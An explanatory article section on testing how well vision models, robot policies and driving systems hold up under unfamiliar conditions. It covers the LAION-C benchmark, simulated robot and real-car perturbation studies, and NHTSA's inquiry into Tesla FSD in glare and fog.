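For a VLM, the count would have to cover every stage of training. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes a case in which an image model and a language model had each learned what a zebra was, but the combined model failed on zebras if the part connecting the two had not been trained on them.

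Researchers who don't have access to the training data can look for signs that a model has memorised test questions. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) checks whether a model is sensitive to the published order of the questions, as it might be if it had memorised the file. Two of 12 combinations of model and benchmark gave a positive result. The paper dismisses one of them because an unrelated model showed the same pattern, which disappeared when the questions were put in another order. This method can detect test questions copied into the training data, but not whether the training images included test conditions such as fog.

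Taking new photographs doesn't solve the problem either. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested forecasting models on figures recorded after their training, and their advantage still depended on which subjects the training had covered. Similarly, the fog in a photograph taken tomorrow may look like the fog in thousands of older pictures. The paper argues that tests should use whole subject areas that were left out of training, which is possible only if developers disclose enough about their training data.

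### LAION-C

Li and colleagues instead made images that are unlikely to exist on the web. They chose 273 ImageNet validation photographs for each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and tool. They then applied six distortions to each photograph at five strengths, which gave about 131,000 images.

| Distortion | What it does | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a photograph of similar average colour | 28 × 28 tiles |
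| Glitched | Moves regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short coloured strokes | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Covers it with small pieces of other photographs | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | Changes of 150–255 levels |

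The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web images than ImageNet-C is. One is the search that found ImageNet-C's types of distortion on the web. But this doesn't establish that LAION-C's distortions are absent from the web. Photo mosaics are familiar, and a public program for making glitched images inspired the glitch effect.

Another sign that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar to models is their difficulty. As distortions got stronger, average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on ImageNet-C but fell steeply on LAION-C. This is weak evidence, because the team had tuned LAION-C's distortions until either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess at the strongest level, so the low scores were partly a result of the design. Familiar images can also be hard to classify.

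The most direct evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images:

FID = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + Tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

Here *μ* is the average of each set's features, *Σ* describes how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, which supports the claim that LAION-C is less typical of the web. But the FID compares whole collections, so a few thousand glitch pictures among 400 million images might not noticeably change it.

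### People and models on LAION-C

The team tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Each person labelled 600 images in a dark room, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. To check that the images were still recognisable, the team also trained a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on 336,000 other photographs with the same distortions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. "Best model" is the highest published score without training on these distortions.

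| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H before training | ViT-H after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
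| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Training on the distortions raised every score, so most of the images still contained enough information to identify the category. The strongest stickers, which cover about 92% of the object, are an exception. The trained model scored only 14.3% on them, compared with about 6% for guessing. The size of the gain is uncertain for shapes and stickers because the paper's separate results for each strength don't match these averages. For shapes before training, the separate results average 12%, not 64%.

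Once a model has been trained on LAION-C, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar images, so Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it except for analysis.

The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and clearly beat them on the checkerboard and the two overlays. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so each comparison is between the best of about six people and the best of 58 models. This favours the models, but their lead on the checkerboard and shapes is too large for it to explain.

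The models may have scored high on overlays without recognising the objects. Li and colleagues suspect that they used scraps of background, such as sky around a bird. Some models had also been trained to fill in hidden parts of images, a task that resembles the overlay tests. This training can't fully explain the high scores, since BEiT-v2-L was trained this way and scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on shapes.

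To compare mistakes, the team measured error consistency:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If they agree on 70% of images, *κ* is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. Most models had values between 0.15 and 0.45. A value of 1 would mean that the model and the person made mistakes on exactly the same images.

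Two people wouldn't reach an agreement score of 1 either, and LAION-C can't show how close they would come, because only one person labelled each image. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measured agreement between people on an older set of distorted pictures, and no model came close to the overall human level.

### Two uses of a robustness score

Li and colleagues argue that only unfamiliar images can measure generalisation. The opposing view is that a deployed system needs to work, regardless of how it learned. If a warehouse has orange lamps, the system's developer should train on pictures taken under those lamps and test on new pictures taken under them. Excluding such pictures from training would give a better test of generalisation, but the system would work less well in the warehouse.

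These views suit different purposes. The warehouse test estimates how well the system will work under the current lamps. It gives little evidence of how the system would work if the owner installed blue ones, so the developer would need a test with conditions left out of training. For CLIP, the score of about 40% is the better guide to how well a web-trained model will label sketches, while the 18% is the better guide to how it will handle a style that the web doesn't contain.

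The developer's argument is strongest when the conditions are known in advance. Someone who sells a model for use in thousands of buildings can't list every lamp, window and camera, and therefore also needs evidence that it generalises.

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, call a concept OOD for a model if the model fails to recognise it in a picture. This definition is useful for listing failures but can't explain them, because a concept counts as OOD only if the model fails on it. Xu and colleagues define OOD by how far people's accuracy falls. Neither definition distinguishes a model that generalises to new conditions from one that met those conditions in training. For example, a distortion that is hard for people can still be common in a model's training data.

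### Whether strange distortions predict results under a tint

No published study appears to have checked whether LAION-C scores predict accuracy under coloured lamps or behind filters. None of LAION-C's distortions closely resembles these conditions. The glitch effect moves the colour channels sideways, and the checkerboard changes brightness, but neither scales red, green and blue by different amounts across the image.

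The rankings also give little reason to expect a precise prediction. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so the same model led on both tests in about 83% of pairs of models. As with ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, differences in model size and training data may explain much of that agreement.

Some evidence suggests that more ordinary synthetic corruptions can predict how models perform in real conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between models' scores on common synthetic corruptions and on real street photographs taken in bad conditions. It concludes that researchers don't need to collect such photographs. This goes too far, because a correlation across models can predict which one will do best but not necessarily how often it will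 fail. The result also concerns street scenes, not tinted glass.

Tints are probably partly familiar to web-trained models, because the web has plenty of sunsets and stage lights but probably few badly tinted photographs. A model could handle orange evening light, which it has often seen, yet fail on photographs taken through a magenta filter. To test this, researchers could photograph the same objects through filters of common and rare colours, then check whether LAION-C or simple channel scaling better predicts how much accuracy each model loses.

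## Robots and vehicles under changed conditions

When a vision model controls a robot, its output changes its next input, which engineers call a closed loop. If the model's estimate of a mug's position is wrong, the arm moves to the wrong place, and the next camera image shows the arm there. A classifier's mistake on one photograph has no such effect on the next. In a closed loop, a small error can grow over many steps, or the model can correct it a moment later.

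Suppose a tint makes a driving model steer slightly too far left, so that the car drifts *b* = 2 centimetres between images. If the model also corrects a share *c* of the car's distance *e* from its proper path each time, then

*e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *c*) × *e*ₜ + *b*

With *c* = 0.2, the distance settles at *b* / *c* = 10 centimetres, which hardly matters. With *c* = 0, the car is 2 metres off course after 100 images. In practice *c* may shrink as the car strays, because training drives rarely include views from the edge of the road.

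A robot's success at a task depends on whether it can recover from mistakes, as well as on its accuracy on single images. Suppose two robots each choose a wrong movement on 1% of images, in a task of 200 steps. If any wrong movement ruins the first robot's task and the mistakes are independent, it succeeds about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If the second robot can recover from every mistake, it always succeeds.

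### Changing the look of a simulated scene

In *It's Not Just More Demos* (July 2026), D'urso, Roy and colleagues tested two simulated robots that had learned by copying recorded demonstrations. One picked up a cube with one arm and passed it to its other arm, and the second stacked a green cube on a yellow one. The team tested four nuisance variables at four levels each, plus six combinations, with 100 attempts in each of the 22 conditions.

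| Change | Passing a cube | Stacking cubes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 90% |
| Appearance of table and background | 9% | 71% |
| Lighting and shadows | 44% | 57% |
| Irrelevant objects nearby | 33% | 0% |
| Surface under the cubes, such as a cloth | 22% | 41% |
| Combinations | 39% | 3% |

Average success over the 22 conditions was 30% for passing and 32% for stacking. The most harmful change differed between the robots, so a developer can't rely on one robot's list of dangerous conditions for another.

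Unexpectedly, the robot passed the cube more often under the combinations than when only the appearance changed, even though five of the six combinations include a changed appearance. Even if it had succeeded every time in the sixth, the other five would average 27%, three times the success rate for appearance alone. One change may partly cancel the effect of another, for example if a cloth covers the recoloured table around the cube.

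D'urso and colleagues also looked for a way to find harmful conditions without running the robot. They gave the model two images of the same moment, one unaltered and one altered, and measured how much its chosen movement changed:

action drift = average over steps of |*N*(movement, altered) − *N*(movement, unaltered)|

Here *N* puts the different parts of a movement on a common scale. The rank correlation between action drift and failure rate was 0.88 for passing and 0.95 for stacking, so comparing pairs of images ranked the conditions well. This comparison can still be wrong in individual cases, because small drifts can add up and the robot can recover from a large drift.

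Action drift also helped choose extra training examples. Twenty examples that covered many different wrong responses raised average success at passing the cube from 30% to 96%, while twenty random ones raised it to 56%. The examples came from the same kinds of conditions as the test, so these figures mostly measure how well the extra training fixed known weaknesses. With new colours, shadow angles and objects, the method still did better at passing the cube, but the methods' results were closer at stacking.

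### Changing the robot's own hardware

A robot's hardware can change while its surroundings stay the same, as when someone bumps a camera or a technician bolts the arm to a different spot. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests such changes on LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks that LIBERO-Plus also uses. It varies eleven hardware properties at five levels each. One of these, table height, applies to only two of the four groups of tasks, so there are 210 conditions. The paper tests nine models, with 500 attempts per condition.

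The eight models that ran all the tasks had an average success rate of 93.2% on normal hardware. The rate fell to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the strongest. The table gives some of the middle-level results.

| What changed | Amount | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the main camera | 20° around the workspace, and about a fifth nearer or further | 45% |
| Direction of the main camera | 10° | 60% |
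| Position of the robot's base | 5 cm and 10° | 69% |
| Direction of every movement | 10° | 75% |
| Position of the camera on the wrist | 1 cm and 4° | 89% |
| Noise in the arm's reported position | 1 cm and 2° | 93% |

The order could change with other amounts, but it agrees with the large effect of viewpoint on still images.

A low score means little if the task has become impossible, so the team checked whether the arm could still do it. They either replayed human demonstrations with the fault cancelled out or used a simple program that knew the arm's true position. The program failed in 30 cases, but at least one model did reasonably well in 29 of them, and models still succeeded 20 times in the remaining case. The program was evidently too weak, so the team kept all the conditions.

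To check whether the objects were still visible, they replayed demonstrations in front of each moved camera and counted the pixels of every object needed for the task. In 5% of the attempts with a changed camera, at least one such object was almost never in view. The published scores include these attempts, so they slightly understate robustness.

The most striking failure came from a model called OpenVLA-OFT. On one group of tasks, it succeeded in 95.2% of attempts with the camera in its normal place, but only 23.2% after the team moved the camera 35 degrees around the workspace and changed its distance. Hidden objects don't explain the drop, since no attempt met the team's definition of one. That definition is lenient, because an object counts as visible if it covers at least 15 pixels in a few frames. But OFT-Plus, which has the same design and extra training on the changes in LIBERO-Plus,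 succeeded in 59.4% of the same attempts, so the images usually contained enough information.

The extra training included changes to the main camera and helped only with those. On everything else, including changes to the wrist camera, the two models scored within two points of each other. A test that moved only the main camera would have made OFT-Plus look robust in general.

Some of the faults don't alter any image directly, and they show how errors build up or disappear. If a calibration error turns every movement by 10 degrees, an arm that reaches for a mug 30 centimetres away ends up 5.2 centimetres from it. If the arm aims for the same point again from its new position, the miss shrinks to 0.9 centimetres. X-VLA outputs target positions, and its success rate fell by less than one point under this fault. The rates of the seven other models that ran all the tasks fell by between 19 and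 38 points. Cui and colleagues suggest that errors add up when a model outputs relative movements, but X-VLA's training also differed, so the output format may not fully explain the gap.

Performance also depends on how often a model receives a new image. OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight movements per image, which normally takes 0.4 seconds. When the controller was slowed so that this took 1.6 seconds, each movement also went too far, and success fell to 10% of its normal level. Allowing four times as long for the task raised success only to 21%, while supplying a new image every 0.4 seconds raised it to 80%. Testing the model on single images could not have revealed this fault, because the images were normal.

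All of this happened in simulation, with one type of arm and one change at a time.

### Driving with altered sensor data

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (July 2026), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco tested a real car that drove itself at 20 kilometres per hour along a public street with curves, parked cars and no lane markings. In some runs, a small neural network turned camera images directly into steering commands. In others, a conventional program found obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and planned a path around them.

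The team collected 72 ways of altering camera images or lidar data. They first applied these to a recorded drive and then, if the computation was fast enough, to live data while the car was moving. They started at the highest severity and lowered it after each failure. The table compares the two tests for some of the camera changes. The error is the average squared difference between the network's steering on altered and unaltered images.

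| Change to the camera image | Error on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Violent steering at the start, except at the lowest severity |
| False colours | 1.76 | Collision after 13–57% of the route |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Too little steering in a bend, after about half of the route |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at the highest severity |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Too much steering, after 72% of the route |
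| High-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail | 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |
| White balance | 0.01 | Completed at the highest severity |

On the recording, raindrops caused eight times as much error as pixelation, but only pixelation stopped the car. The average error doesn't show where errors happen, and most failures happened in a few places, such as a bend in the middle of the route, where the car had little room to recover.

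Lidar tests showed a similar mismatch between detection losses and driving failures. Randomly thinning the laser points made the program miss 26% of the obstacles it had found in the original data, yet the car completed the route. Impulse noise made it miss less than 4%, but the car failed at every severity level. The team saw vehicles briefly disappear from the program's output and reappear. These gaps barely change an average over the whole drive, but losing a parked car for half a second can be enough to cause a collision.

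For the camera network, the rank correlation between error on the recording and failure on the road was 0.56. The five worst settings on the recording included none of the five worst on the road. This correlation is much weaker than the link that D'urso and colleagues found, but they had 100 attempts per condition, whereas the car made about one run per setting. Chance could therefore have decided some of the results on the road, which would weaken the correlation even if the test on recordings was good.

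The network did worse in real weather than its results with computed raindrops suggested. The team drove the full route three times in each of four conditions (a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops). The original network finished one of the 12 runs. It got through 35–61% of the route with raindrops, and in low sun it collided every time, twice after less than 15% of the route. These runs were on different days and a longer route than the tests with computed raindrops, so the comparison isn't exact.

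A copy of the network with extra training on computer-generated image changes finished all 12 runs. The changes included glare and raindrops, so prior exposure partly explains its success. But they didn't closely resemble the real conditions, so the result is encouraging for developers who can't collect enough images in bad weather. Both networks were trained on the same street, so the runs are weak evidence of how they would perform elsewhere.

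### An investigation of driver assistance in glare and dust

In October 2024, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began examining how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) handles poor visibility, after reports of four crashes. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision, and it relies only on cameras to view the road. Part of the system is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

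NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes that the agency had identified by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also said that its new way of processing camera data eliminates the effect of glare, but NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

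NHTSA then moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency wrote that the data "raise concerns", which is not a finding that the system is defective. Nine crashes also don't give a failure rate without the distance that cars drove in such conditions, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

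The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asked for monthly mileage, test results for the new processing and details of every warning before each crash.

### From operating conditions to a test list

In vehicle engineering, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. It might cover city streets up to 50 kilometres per hour, by day, in clear air or light fog. To design tests for this domain, a developer can work out how each condition affects the image and choose measurable settings, including some at or just beyond the domain's limits. The table gives an invented example.

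| Condition | Effect on the image | Settings to test |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | Glare and long shadows when the sun is low | Sun 60°, 20° and 5° above the horizon |
| Clear air or light fog | Contrast falls with distance | Visibility of 1,000, 300 and 100 metres |
| Any windscreen on sale | Tint | Clear, green and blue glass |
| Normal wear | Camera no longer points where it did | Camera turned by 0°, 2° and 5° |

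Nine runs are enough to cover every pair of these settings, though not every combination of three.

Each test also needs a required result, and NHTSA's questions to Tesla are a useful model. The agency asked in which conditions the system stays switched on, in which it hands control to the driver, and which it can't recognise. It also asked how long each warning takes, and how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

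At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 28 metres during a driver's two-second reaction time, then another 16 metres under firm braking. A vision system that warns the driver must therefore detect a stopped vehicle from at least 44 metres away. If fog cuts its range to 30 metres, the warning comes too late for the driver to stop in time, even if the system correctly identifies every vehicle within that range.

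A list like this still contains only what somebody thought to include. Experts can also misjudge which items matter. Cui and colleagues predicted in writing that changing the controller's speed would do little harm, but at one setting it was the most harmful change of all.

A stated limit such as "no dense fog" protects people only if the car can detect dense fog, and the crashes that NHTSA reviewed raise doubts about this ability. Developers therefore have to test the warning system as well as the driving.

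Tests at fixed settings also leave out the moments when conditions change. A car might drive well in a dark tunnel and in low sun, yet fail to detect the vehicle ahead for a second at the tunnel's exit while the camera adjusts its exposure.
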